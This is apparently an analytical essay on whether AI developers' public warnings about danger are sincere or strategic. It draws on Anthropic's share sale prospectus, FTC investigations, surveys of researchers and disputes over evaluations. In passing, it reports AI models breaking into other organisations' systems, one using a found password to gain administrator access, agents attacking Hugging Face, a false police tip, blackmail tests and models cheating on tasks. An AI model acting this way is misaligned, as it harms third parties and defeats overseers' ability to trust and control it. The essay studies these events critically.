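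Anthropic sold 980 million shares. If the price had fallen $10 below the offer price and buyers had blamed a risk that the prospectus left out, they could have recovered at most $9.8 billion. If Anthropic's lawyers thought that leaving out one paragraph carried a one in 10,000 chance of that payout, the omission would have an expected cost of $980,000, while writing the paragraph would cost perhaps a few thousand dollars in fees. Under those assumptions, they would include the paragraph and do the same for each further risk.

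Hardly anything deters a company from overstating risks in its prospectus. The SEC's rules discourage listing generic risks and require a short summary when the risk section runs past 15 pages. Anthropic's was six times that length. But a company that writes too much usually just gets a letter from the SEC's staff asking for changes before the sale. A buyer who paid less because the prospectus was too gloomy has lost nothing. Someone who sold shares too cheaply because the company exaggerated a danger might have a claim under the general rule against fraud, but would have to prove that the company misled people knowingly or recklessly.

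A long list of risks is weak evidence of either sincerity or hype, because a company would have written one whether it was frightened, boastful or merely well advised.

The warning about extinction is even weaker evidence. Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) asked how the lawyers would handle it, and part of the answer is that it barely affects the price. Mowshowitz pointed out that if AI killed everyone, Anthropic's shares and bonds would perform identically. So would everything else an investor might own, so even an investor who puts the chance of extinction at 10 per cent has no financial reason to buy a different share. By contrast, a 10 per cent chance that a court orders Anthropic alone to pay $500 billion would take $50 billion off the company's expected value, and an investor could avoid that loss by buying something else.

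The State of AI, a small news site, had predicted that Anthropic's lawyers would describe the risk of extinction in terms of legal costs, harm to reputation and new regulation. They also described the risk in plain words, but Chakravorti found that the prospectus mostly treats harms as possible costs to Anthropic and contains little about how its products could harm everyone else.

The prospectus is most useful on past events. Courts have held that a company can mislead investors by warning that something might happen when it already has. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders pursue such a claim against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had repeated its standard warnings after finding a software flaw. That would explain why the first risk Anthropic lists is that its models *have* misbehaved. The prospectus also says that four of its models got into other organisations' systems during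 tests, and that one of them used a password it had found to gain administrator access and read somebody's personal information. A false statement there could cost billions of dollars, so the prospectus is a more reliable source for these facts than a blog post. It reveals less about why Anthropic disclosed them, because the law gave the company little choice.

Anthropic's prospectus also listed the company's own warnings as a risk. Chakravorti quotes it as saying that Anthropic's public statements about AI's dangers "may be used against us in litigation". This had already started to happen in the industry. A coalition of advocacy groups was suing Anthropic and other developers, claiming that they had knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm. A developer that has spent years describing that harm will find it hard to argue that it didn't know.

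### The sale and the weeks after it

Anthropic priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, above the $70 to $78 it had proposed earlier that month. It raised $81.3 billion, the most any company has raised in an initial public offering, and another $26 billion from a private placement led by its suppliers, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Google. The National's *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price after volatile Nasdaq debut* (2026) reports that investors ordered about six times as many shares as were available. While protesters stood outside the building, Amodei rang the opening bell and promised that the company would "not bend to either business or political pressure". The founders control 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, so outside shareholders cannot outvote them on those matters, but the founders' own wealth now depends on the share price.

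| Date in November 2026 | Share price | Against the $83 offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19, opening | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 24, close | $81.91 | −1% |
| 25, lowest point | $73.85 | −11% |
| 25, close | $82.79 | −0.3% |
| 27, close | $91.88 | +11% |
| 30, close | $106.45 | +28% |

The price went below $83 at times in that first full week, which is the condition for the kind of lawsuit the long list guards against. The German market report *Anthropic Aktie* attributed the fall mainly to a general drop in technology shares, not to anything Anthropic had done. By 30 November the shares had recovered to $106.45, the last close given in finanzen.at's *Anthropic Stock Is Following SpaceX's Path. Should Investors Be Concerned?* (2026). Existing shareholders may sell up to 303 million more shares from 15 December. The price moved so much in a week and a half that it cannot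 show whether investors found the warnings frightening, attractive or irrelevant.

### The Federal Trade Commission's inquiry

While the SEC protects investors, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) protects consumers. On 30 September, the FTC confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies for possible "unfair or deceptive" conduct and harm to consumers, according to Bot Mutiny's *FTC Confirms Probe of OpenAI, Anthropic Over Consumer Risks* (2026), which summarised reports by CBS and ABC. Neither broadcaster could say what conduct the agency was investigating.

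The summer's break-ins may not have been the original cause of the FTC's inquiry, though they are the obvious one. The FTC opened the inquiry during the summer, and Axios reported in September that it had begun before OpenAI admitted that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. In October, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*, Anthropic's models tried to get into government websites, and one sent the Philadelphia police a false tip about a murder.

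In the middle of that month the FTC sent both companies formal demands for documents, as the agency confirmed to CBS News (*FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*). It asked for records of safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. According to Engadget, the FTC also asked for some of the companies' marketing materials and planned to question their top executives. The inquiry also covers the evaluator METR, according to Capelouto and Gold's *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (2026).

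Under the FTC's 1983 policy statement on deception, a company deceives if it says or omits something that is likely to mislead customers who are acting reasonably, and if the point is material, meaning likely to affect what they buy or do. The FTC need not prove intent to deceive. It also expects advertisers to have a reasonable basis for factual claims before they make them.

Understating a danger easily meets this test. If a developer tells customers that its agent stays within its instructions, but its own records show that the agent often doesn't, the developer has misled any business that connected the agent to its files about something that mattered. The state lawsuits also concern understated danger. Eight attorneys general sued OpenAI in October under consumer protection laws. California followed in November, alleging that OpenAI had misled the public by knowingly developing models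 without the necessary safeguards, according to Asianet Newsable's *After Blockbuster Anthropic IPO, OpenAI Wants AI Rivals To Agree*.

Overstating a danger can fail the same test, and the FTC has acted on this before. In 2019, Office Depot and its software supplier, Support.com, paid $35 million to settle allegations that a free computer check had falsely reported signs of malware to get customers to pay for repairs. An AI developer would be in a similar position if it exaggerated what its models could do to a company's network and then sold that company a security product. A claim that a model can break into well-protected systems describes what a product can do, and it may lead a customer to pay more.

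The law would be much harder to apply to other warnings. Amodei's essay and Altman's Senate testimony were political speech, which the US constitution protects far more strongly than advertising. A prediction that some future system may kill everyone is an opinion about something no customer can buy yet. System cards fall in between. A developer could call one a scientific report, and the FTC could answer that the company publishes it the day the product goes on sale and quotes it to customers.

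The FTC's demand for marketing materials matters because the agency can compare a developer's press releases and system cards with its internal test records, which would show what the developer knew when it wrote them. Outsiders can compare only the public documents. The FTC's comparison could expose exaggeration as well as concealment. Nothing made public so far suggests that the agency is looking for exaggeration, and it has more reason to look for concealment, because in the incidents that prompted the inquiry, models did more harm than their makers had led people to expect.

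Chris Mufarrige, who runs the FTC's consumer protection work and is President Trump's nominee for a seat on the commission, appeared before the Senate on 1 December. Asked about Google's AI features in schools, he said he could not discuss non-public investigations, according to Boursorama's *La FTC s'intéresse à l'IA de Google dans les établissements scolaires*. The FTC had not by then announced any finding or charge against Anthropic or OpenAI.

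## How to tell sincere precaution from strategic alarm

The FTC can demand a developer's internal records, but most people have to judge a danger claim from public evidence. Whether the claim is true and why the developer made it are separate questions. Newport, in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm*, treats the people pursuing superintelligence as eccentrics who are "far too weird" to act reasonably. If he is right, a developer could sincerely warn of something that will never happen. The Estonian business newspaper Äripäev made nearly the opposite judgement in a September 2026 editorial, *Amodei, Muski ja teiste jutt AI pidurdamisest ei mõju üdini siiralt*. It called the danger of losing control of AI entirely real, but doubted the developers' motives for announcing it when and how they did.

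A developer can believe a warning and still profit from it, so it helps to ask what the developer would have said with nothing to gain. Here, a developer is sincere if it would have issued much the same warning, and strategic if it would have said much less or nothing.

### Seven tests and how to game them

Observers can start by asking what the developer gave up. A sacrifice is informative if a strategic developer would not have found it worthwhile, as with the costly signals described earlier. Developers can appear to pass this test by giving up something they did not value, such as the chance to publish weights they meant to keep private, or sales of a model they lacked the chips to serve. They can also announce an open-ended restriction, get attention for it, and lift the restriction a few weeks later. Observers should therefore estimate what the developer would have done anyway, and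 check after a few months whether the restriction is still in place.

Outside confirmation is better evidence of whether a claim is true than of why the developer made it. A developer can influence the result by choosing the testers, limiting what they may examine or giving them a version of the model that suits its case. It can also get a small claim confirmed and cite that confirmation in support of a larger one. For example, readers might wrongly think the British government's network tests of Claude Mythos Preview also confirm Anthropic's count of previously unknown flaws.

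Even without outside testers, a developer can publish enough detail for others to check its claim, including how many attempts it made, what instructions it gave and which safeguards it had switched off. *What if We're Already "Solving" Alignment?* (Hanania, 2026) compares many alarming AI tests to crashing cars after removing the seatbelts and airbags, then concluding that cars are inherently unsafe. Such tests can still be useful, since attackers remove safeguards too, but readers need to know which safeguards were off. Developers can still appear open by publishing hundreds of pages that leave out the most important figure. They can also cite security as a reason for secrecy, and sometimes that reason is valid.

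If a developer's warning is sincere, its conduct should match. Albert Fox Cahn, who runs a non-profit opposed to mass surveillance, applied this test when he told The Atlantic (*AI Doomerism Is a Decoy*, 2023) that the extinction warnings looked like sophisticated public relations from a company "going full speed ahead" with the technology. A developer can easily pass the test by taking visible steps that change little, or by presenting existing plans as precautions.

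Statements made privately, or before the warning became profitable, are good evidence of belief because the speaker had less reason to pretend. But people with long records can choose the quotations that suit them, and private remarks usually reach the public through someone who has their own opinion on the matter. Repeating a warning for years also does little to show whether it is sincere. John Thickstun of Cornell University told Hindustan Times (*When AI companies sell models and fear, read between the lines*) that OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face attack belonged to "the same messaging campaign" that had begun with GPT-2 in 2019. An admirer could cite the same seven years of warnings as proof of consistent concern.

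A developer that publishes only frightening results is probably selecting them, so observers should check whether it also publishes null results and embarrassing ones. This check is easy to game because outsiders can't see what remains unpublished, and a company can release a minor embarrassment to appear honest about everything else. Developers could largely solve the problem by publishing a list of their planned tests before running them, so that outsiders would notice a missing result.

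Finally, observers can ask whom the developer's preferred rules would bind. In 2026 dozens of technology companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, signed an open letter warning of AI-run cyberattacks and asking governments to fund cyber defence and give hospitals and water utilities access to "capable defensive AI". Some of the signatories sell such tools. Common Dreams' *Watchdog Denounces 'Staggering and Disgusting' Hypocrisy of AI Industry Giants* quotes JB Branch of the watchdog group Public Citizen, who replied that a threat serious enough for urgent government action also justified binding rules on the companies. A developer can game this test by endorsing rules that describe what it already does, or by supporting a strict bill in public while lobbying to weaken it.

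### Adding up the evidence

None of these tests is decisive, so observers need a way to combine them. For each piece of evidence, they can estimate how likely a sincere developer would be to produce it and how likely a strategic one would be. Dividing the sincere figure by the strategic figure gives the likelihood ratio, which shows how far the evidence should move their opinion:

new odds of sincerity = old odds of sincerity × likelihood ratio

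Suppose an observer thinks a developer is equally likely to be sincere or strategic. The developer then publishes a trial in which its model gave no uplift. The observer guesses that 60 per cent of sincere developers would publish such a result, but only 20 per cent of strategic ones. Publication is therefore three times as likely from a sincere developer, which raises the chance that this one is sincere from 50 to 75 per cent. If the observer instead learned that the developer had hidden the result, the chance would fall to about 33 per cent, because by the same guesses 40 per cent of sincere developers and 80 per cent of strategic ones would hide it.

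Another piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3 would raise the odds to 9 to 1, or 90 per cent, but only if it is independent of the earlier evidence. A developer that withholds a model both gives something up and acts in line with its warning, so this one decision passes both tests. Counting it twice would give 90 per cent when the evidence supports only 75.

Gaming weakens a test by bringing the ratio closer to 1. Suppose strategic developers notice that null results earn trust, and half of them start publishing theirs. The ratio falls from 3 to 1.2, and the same trial now raises the chance that a developer is sincere from 50 to only 55 per cent.

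If both kinds of developer would produce a piece of evidence equally often, the ratio is exactly 1 and the estimate should not change. The warning itself is often evidence of this kind, because a sincere developer would warn the public of a danger and so would a strategic one that expected to profit. The same applies to a system card released on launch day and to a long list of risks in a prospectus. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes how commentators treat the builders' alarm either as proof that the danger is serious or as proof of a hidden financial motive. Each side takes the alarm as confirmation of its theory without asking whether it fits the other theory just as well.

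Sometimes people disagree about the ratio itself. The blogger Scott Alexander wrote an essay against what he calls SURA, short for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". He argued that a company that fears its technology need not stop building it while competitors continue. He supports a global pause, but wants careful companies to remain in the race in case no pause comes. Zvi Mowshowitz disagreed in *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, writing that anyone who keeps building something that might kill everyone needs "a damn good reason". If Alexander is right, both sincere and strategic developers would keep building, so Anthropic's decision to do so reveals little about its motives. If Mowshowitz is right, more sincere developers would stop, so Anthropic's decision to continue is evidence against its sincerity.

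Knowing that a developer is sincere also helps less than one might expect in judging whether its claim is true, and it hardly helps once somebody independent has checked the claim. Suppose sincere developers' danger claims are right 70 per cent of the time and strategic developers' claims 30 per cent. An observer who is 50 per cent sure that the developer is sincere should give the claim a 50 per cent chance of being true, and one who is 75 per cent sure should give it 60 per cent. If outsiders then run a test and get a result that is nine times as likely when the claim is true as when it is false, the first observer's estimate should rise to 90 per cent and the second's to 93 per cent.

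### The eight cases compared

In the table, "yes" means the developer did well on a test, and "no" means it did badly or its sacrifice was trivial. A dash means the test did not apply or there was too little evidence to judge.

| Case | Gave something up | Outsiders confirmed it | Gave enough detail | Conduct matched | Said it before it paid | Published unwelcome results | Would bear the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
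| GPT-2, 2019 | No | Partly | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes | – |
| The case for regulation, 2023–26 | No | No | No | Partly | Yes | – | Partly |
| Biological-weapons findings | Partly | No | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes | No |
| Blackmail test, 2025 | No | Partly | Yes | Yes | – | Yes | – |
| Espionage report, 2025 | No | No | No | Partly | – | Yes | – |
| Claude Mythos Preview, 2026 | Partly | Yes | Partly | Partly | – | Partly | – |
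| OpenAI's agents and Astra, 2026 | Yes | Yes | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Warnings before the share sale, 2026 | No | No | Partly | Partly | Yes | Partly | Yes |

These answers are judgements, and another reader might change several of them. Counting the yeses would also be a mistake, because a "yes" can have a likelihood ratio of 5 in one row and barely more than 1 in another. Anthropic's prospectus, for instance, disclosed embarrassing incidents, but securities law gave the company little choice.

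The two kinds of evidence that conflict most clearly are outside confirmation and leaders' earlier statements. Outsiders confirmed the most in the cases of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's agents, where the claims were about what existing models could do. The developers' leaders had held their views longest in the cases of GPT-2, regulation and the share sale, where the claims were about harms that might come later. People who warn of extinction therefore have some of the best evidence of sincerity, even though their claims are among the least supported. Readers depend most on a developer's motives when nobody can check its claims.

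The tests also give conflicting results for OpenAI in 2026. The company paused training and shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which cost it more than any other precaution in the table. But it had said nothing about its agents' use of the German wiki until reporters found out. Both facts make sense if OpenAI took the danger seriously but did not want to look careless. A single verdict of "sincere" or "strategic" would hide the difference between how the company responded to danger and how openly it disclosed it.

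In its espionage report, Anthropic admitted that Claude had invented data, which counts as an unwelcome result. The admission made the report look more candid but did not make its other claims easier to verify.

The biological-weapons findings come closest in the table to a sincere precaution against an unconfirmed danger. Anthropic did what its policy required and helped pay for a trial that could have embarrassed it. The last column is "no" because rules against publishing dangerous weights would mainly restrict open-weight competitors, even if the closed developers are sincere.

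### Alexander's argument that there is no plot

Alexander (2026) thinks the question of motive is much easier than this. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, published on 15 October 2026, calls three theories about the warnings "clearly false": that they advertise the product, that they distract people from present harms, and that they prepare the way for regulatory capture. He argues that experts with no ties to the big companies are just as worried, that the companies' leaders were giving the same warnings before they had companies, and that a plot of this kind would be "incredibly dumb".

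His main evidence about unaffiliated experts is a survey by Grace and colleagues for AI Impacts, a research group that has questioned AI researchers since 2016. *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian article in Portfolio, reports that AI Impacts emailed 19,874 addresses of people who had published research in 2023 at any of six leading conferences and journals. The group received 2,052 replies (10 per cent) and analysed 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. Respondents answered in December 2024, but AI Impacts did not publish the results until September 2026.

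The researchers' median estimate of the chance that future AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" was 10 per cent, and their average was 18.3 per cent. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports a median of 5 per cent and an average of 16.2 per cent for the 2023 round. When AI Impacts combined three versions of the 2024 question, 51 per cent of respondents gave at least a 10 per cent chance. Alexander also cites the 72 per cent who wanted more research on AI safety.

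The low response rate leaves room for bias. Suppose that only 30 per cent of the invited researchers put the risk at 10 per cent or more, and that 17 per cent of that group replied, compared with 7 per cent of everyone else. The overall response rate would be 10 per cent and worried researchers would make up 51 per cent of the replies, matching the figures AI Impacts reported. This is only an illustration, and no published evidence shows that worried researchers were more likely to reply. But self-selection can have large effects. People attending a public event on the subject at Harvard University answered a similar question beforehand, giving an average of 50.5 per cent. The researchers who surveyed them attributed the high average partly to who had chosen to attend.

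Answers also depend on wording. In the 2023 round, the share giving at least a 10 per cent chance ranged from 37.8 to 51.4 per cent between questions. *Will Humanity Be Rendered Obsolete by AI?* (2025) repeats this range. In 2024 the researchers gave machines an even chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people by 2042, but when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the date moved to 2098. Their forecasts shifted by 56 years with the phrasing, so their views about extinction are probably imprecise too. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 to speak freely about the danger, told the BBC that a 10 per cent chance of extinction within a decade was not unreasonable, but added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it" (IBTimes Australia's *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026)).

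Respondents who saw a serious risk did not all want to slow down. When asked which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34 per cent chose faster, 29 per cent the current pace and 34 per cent slower. More of them worried about AI spreading false information (83 per cent) than about a powerful AI with badly set goals (46 per cent). Portfolio also cites a different study of more than 4,000 AI researchers in which only 3 per cent named existential risk as their main concern. That figure counts against the idea that the field talks mostly about existential risk, although a person can consistently give extinction a 10 per cent chance and still worry more about fraud.

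Opinion may have moved since then, as Alexander suspects. In November 2026, *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reported a new survey in which more than half of the AI researchers favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. The new survey may have sampled different people and used different wording, which could explain part of the rise from 34 per cent.

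Another survey, by the MIT AI Risk Initiative, questioned 272 experts, most of whom had worked on AI's risks or governance. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 20 per cent of those invited through two of its recruitment channels took part. According to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?*, the experts saw a 10 per cent chance of catastrophic harm within five years unless developers and governments added safeguards. But "catastrophic" there could mean $100 billion in losses, which is far short of extinction.

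These surveys show that AI companies did not invent the fear of catastrophe, but they don't quite show that outsiders are "just as concerned" as insiders. AI Impacts thinks its sample contains too few people from frontier companies, which suits Alexander's aim of hearing from outsiders but rules out a comparison. The alarmed insiders also seem more worried than the typical respondent. Evan Hubinger's estimate of more than 10 per cent is for a single decade, while the survey question had no time limit. Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* notes that he was giving a personal view and considers the risk from today's models low.

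Concern from outsiders is also stronger evidence that a danger is real than that the developer warning of it is sincere. A strategic developer would benefit from picking a danger that respected scientists already fear, much as Yandle's bootleggers benefited from sincere Baptists. Hinton's fears make it more reasonable to worry about extinction, but a sincere chief executive and a strategic one could both quote him.

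Alexander's evidence from people who resigned bears more directly on motive. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, although this could have cost him $2 million in shares. Paul Christiano, who left OpenAI in 2021 to found a non-profit, said in September 2026 that he saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning*). Their departures, like Coxon's, are good evidence of what they believed, but little evidence about the executives who stayed.

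### What Amodei said in 2013 and 2017

Alexander's best evidence about the leaders themselves concerns Dario Amodei, who was a biophysics researcher at Stanford in 2013, two years before OpenAI existed. On 27 October that year, he joined a long discussion about the strategy of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on the danger of superintelligent machines. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a MIRI research fellow and the best-known advocate of the view that such machines would probably kill everyone, was also in the discussion. Amodei had no AI company to promote, so his interest in the subject clearly came before he had a financial stake in it.

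But Alexander overstates the case when he says that the leaders gave "the exact same warnings" then. Amodei was one of the sceptics. Yudkowsky described an AI that is told to maximise smiling faces and fills the universe with them instead of making people happy. According to MIRI's (2014) summary, Amodei and the computer scientist Jacob Steinhardt found this class of failure implausible. In the transcript, Open Philanthropy's *A conversation about MIRI strategy* (2014), Amodei discusses systems whose inner workings nobody understands, a description that also fits today's language models. He was "skeptical" that an AI built with such methods "would necessarily be dangerous", though he could see how it might happen. He agreed with Yudkowsky that an error in a system that rewrites itself could permanently distort its purpose. He also thought it fairly easy to get people to act on safety concerns.

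Amodei's statements from 2017 are closer to what he says now. By then he worked on safety at OpenAI, which was still a non-profit with no chatbot to sell. In a podcast interview that Alexander quotes, he said the safety team was himself and Christiano, with a third person about to join. He feared an arms race in which companies neglected safety to get ahead, and hoped they could cooperate. That year he also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, who proposed to OpenAI's executives a coalition of AI laboratories that would eventually work with an international body. Hedley later told *The New Yorker* that Greg Brockman, now OpenAI's president, kept asking how this would help them raise money and win.

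Amodei's essay of September 2026 made much the same proposal, so he had supported coordination nine years before Anthropic had shares to sell. That is strong evidence that he believes in it, but it does not explain why he became more worried about the danger after 2013. Progress in AI could explain this, since the models of 2026 can do things nobody could demonstrate in 2013, but his interests also changed over the same period.

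Amodei's conduct at OpenAI also complicates the record. The Effective Altruism Forum post *Anthropic's leading researchers acted as moderate accelerationists* argues that Anthropic's future founders sped up the AI race by scaling up OpenAI's GPT models while voicing concern about safety. Amodei could have feared an arms race and thought it safer to be in the lead, much as Alexander argues for careful companies. But the scaling work doesn't show his motive, because someone who only wanted to win would have done the same engineering.

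### Would a plot be foolish?

Several writers support Alexander's claim that the supposed plot makes no commercial sense. Obsolete's *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, a 2024 essay, argues that if talk of extinction helped the industry, the heads of the largest technology companies should promote it most. Most of them dismissed the idea, and only Elon Musk said explicitly that AI could threaten human existence. This is good evidence against an industry-wide plot, though a younger company that needs investors may profit from alarm even if Microsoft would not.

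The warnings have also made powerful enemies. President Trump dismissed talk of risks to humanity as a "HOAX" designed to help China, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic and OpenAI Sound the Alarm on AI Safety* (2026). In his essay *AI Could Be Dangerous*, the former US congressman Kinzinger blames the industry's own predictions for much of the opposition to data centres. The investor Gavin Baker had already made the same complaint about Amodei's predictions.

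Mowshowitz adds in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther* that AI companies, especially Anthropic, discourage their staff from discussing extinction in public, mostly through social pressure. He argues that a company using extinction as marketing would not do this. But a company that wanted to profit from fear would also want to control the message, letting its chief executive speak while keeping junior researchers quiet. The pressure on staff is therefore weaker evidence against the marketing theory than he suggests. It counts most against the simplest version, in which any publicity about extinction helps the company.

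### Belief, emphasis and timing

Alexander's argument is strong against the idea that executives made up a danger they do not believe in. Many critics make a smaller claim, that even sincere developers choose when to speak, which danger to stress and what remedy to propose, and that commercial interests affect those choices. Serazio called the warnings part of a sales pitch but allowed that the risks could be real. David Krueger, a researcher who shares the fear of extinction, told Canadian MPs that the story of a corporate publicity stunt was "demonstrably false", then added that companies might sometimes exaggerate to hype their products (openparliament.ca).

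The Associated Press reported that experts and former government evaluators thought Anthropic and OpenAI had used Jacob Coxon's resignation to present themselves as cautious leaders that September, shortly before the midterm elections and the companies' planned share sales. Sarah Shoker, who once led OpenAI's geopolitics team, said that talk of extinction drew attention away from dangers that already exist, such as the use of AI in weapons. Anthropic replied that it had been calling for regulation for years, and OpenAI that it had recently paused training of its most advanced models. Both replies are evidence of sincerity, but neither addresses Shoker's complaint about which dangers the companies chose to discuss.

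Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* suggests that the industry has promoted the myth of its own genius so successfully that it now believes it. This can happen without a company lying. People who expect AI to become overwhelmingly powerful are more likely to join an AI company, investors are more likely to fund them, and colleagues confirm what they already think. Their warnings would then pass every test of sincerity, including the private conversations, and still be wrong in a direction that suits the business.

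The timing of the September warnings cannot settle the dispute. Alexander himself says that they had "recently crescendoed", but the share sale would explain that as well as the Hugging Face attack, which had given everyone a new reason to worry. It is more useful to compare what a developer tells different audiences in the same period, because its incentives change while its beliefs stay the same. Anthropic's account of the espionage campaign was more dramatic in its post for general readers than in the full report, and its prospectus described extinction more mildly than its chief executive does. Hasty summarising may explain the first difference and lawyers' caution the second, but in both cases the audience affected how dangerous the technology sounded.

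## Whether developers overstate or understate danger more often

Developers adjust how dangerous their technology sounds to suit the audience, so it matters whether they overstate or understate the danger more often. Bias means the gap between the danger a developer claimed and the danger that an independent measurement, or later events, showed. Suppose a developer reports that its model completes 40 per cent of a set of hacking tasks, and outside testers get 55 per cent from the same model. The bias is minus 15 points, an understatement. A single gap may be luck, so a developer leans one way only if its gaps fall mostly on that side over many claims. Motive is not part of the definition, because a sincere developer with poor tests can be as biased as a cynical one.

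### Why the gap is hard to measure

Few outsiders get to test these models. METR's *Featured Research* lists six joint projects with developers between October 2025 and August 2026, several of which reviewed a developer's reasoning without making new measurements. METR takes no payment for this work but accepts access to models and free use of them. It also does not always have final approval over what it publishes. For example, OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's June post on GPT-5.6 Sol.

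Two honest testers can also get different answers. When METR (2026) began measuring how long a software task GPT-5.6 Sol could complete, it found that the result depended heavily on how it detected and treated cheating. Suppose a model solves 50 of 100 tasks properly, passes another 20 by cheating and fails the other 30. It scores 50 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 62.5 per cent if the tester excludes those 20 tasks. A developer that claimed 60 per cent would be overstating the score under the first rule, understating it under the second and about right under the third.

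Checking a developer's claim can be unreliable because models change between the claim and the check, as Mythos Preview did. Later events are also an unreliable test, because a warning that leads people to fix a flaw can look exaggerated afterwards. Any count of claims will miss cases where a developer understated a danger by saying nothing.

### The case for understatement

Under most safety policies, a developer that declares a threshold crossed has to pay for new safeguards, and the developer runs the tests that decide whether it was crossed. Anthropic has admitted that this gave it a reason not to declare thresholds crossed. Williams and Freund report in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI commentary, that the company gave this incentive as one reason for rewriting its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. The old policy attached very expensive measures, or even a pause, to the higher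 thresholds, and failing to declare one crossed could mislead the public about the risk.

In 2025 Zach Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, reviewed the evaluation reports of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic and concluded that they mostly did not support the companies' claims that their models were safe. He mainly objected that developers published strong scores and then declared the model not dangerous without saying what score would have changed their minds. OpenAI's o3 matched or beat human experts on three of four biology tests, and the fourth was close to being unable to distinguish good models from each other. OpenAI still placed o3 just below its High threshold and did not explain how it had drawn the line. Google DeepMind said that Gemini 2.5 Pro did not help consistently enough at the hardest stages of making a weapon, but it shared results only from six multiple-choice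 tests, without human scores for comparison. Anthropic judged Claude Sonnet 4 to be below its threshold largely by showing that it was weaker than Opus 4.

Stein-Perlman also thought that developers elicited too little from their models. On part of a test of AI research skills, Claude Sonnet 3.6 scored 0.21 when Anthropic tested it, though it had scored 0.51 when METR did. The newer Sonnet 3.7 scored 0.24 in Anthropic's testing, so the gap between the testers was ten times the gap between the models. Other researchers repeated some of Meta's hacking tests with better elicitation, and the score on one set of tasks rose from 5 to 100 per cent.

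Counting attempts differently can change a score by as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its one test of AI research, allowing a single try, and later recalculated it with several tries as about 0.72. Extra tries can explain a jump of that size, since a model that solves a task 15 per cent of the time will solve it at least once in eight independent tries about 73 per cent of the time. The higher figure is the right one if the user can recognise the good answer among the eight, which is easy for a program that either runs or doesn't and hard for a plan to grow a virus.

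Stein-Perlman acknowledged that he cherry-picked the examples of weak elicitation because developers publish too little for a systematic study. The examples show that scores can be far too low, but not how often this happens.

The developers have answered Stein-Perlman mostly through what they published later. Google conceded his point about attempts in its recalculation. Within months of his first review, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI all said that their best models might have dangerous biological abilities, which moved the argument from the models to the safeguards. In his second review, he thought that Anthropic and OpenAI had published reasonable evidence for their filters, that Google DeepMind had published almost none, and that xAI's claims were doubtful. He also noticed that Anthropic had narrowed its security standard just before it had to meet it, so that the standard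 no longer covered many of its own staff. He presumed that Anthropic could not have met the original.

Late disclosure of incidents is also evidence that developers understate danger. For example, OpenAI's agents had used a German wiki for weeks before the company admitted it.

### The case for overstatement

Most of the evidence that developers overstate danger comes from threat reports and launch announcements. Anthropic did not define the 80 to 90 per cent figure in its espionage report, and it announced thousands of flaws found by Mythos Preview a month before it published a broad error rate. In Anthropic's Firefox test, Mythos Preview built a working exploit in 72 per cent of its attempts, but nearly always from the same two flaws, and the rate fell to 4.4 per cent when Anthropic's researchers removed them. Anthropic's blackmail test showed that the behaviour was possible, but it was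 presented to the public as likely, mostly in headlines that Anthropic did not write.

Developers' own staff may also overrate their models, even when they are not advertising them. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*, METR collected informal polls in which Anthropic's employees guessed that the newest internal model let them work about 12 times as fast. That was double what they had reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence and estimated that the company as a whole was improving its models about twice as fast as before. The two numbers measure different things, since a person who writes code 12 times as fast still has to wait for experiments to finish.

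Staff opinion can also support a lower estimate of danger. In February 2026, when testing could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 had reached Anthropic's threshold for automating AI research, Anthropic relied on a survey of employees to conclude that it had not. Mowshowitz complained about this at the time in *Claude Opus 4.6*. METR (2026) later reviewed the section of Anthropic's risk report that used the survey and found the sample too small and the questions too coarse to reveal much about the risk. It also noticed that Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no". A developer that can choose when to trust its employees' impressions can use them to overstate or understate danger.

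### Eleven claims and what became of them

The table lists claims from the earlier cases and from Anthropic's 2026 safety documents. For each claim, someone outside the company measured the same thing or later events provided relevant evidence.

| Claim | Where the developer made it | What the check showed | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 might be misused at scale (2019) | Announcement | No strong evidence of misuse nine months later | Over |
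| Anthropic cannot rule out that Opus 4 helps with biological weapons (2025) | Threshold decision | Laboratory trial found no clear gain for novices, but was too small to exclude one | About right |
| Claude made thousands of requests per second (2025) | Post for general readers | Corrected next day to several per second | Over |
| Mythos Preview beats all but the best humans at hacking (2026) | Announcement | First model to finish the AI Security Institute's 32-step attack | About right |
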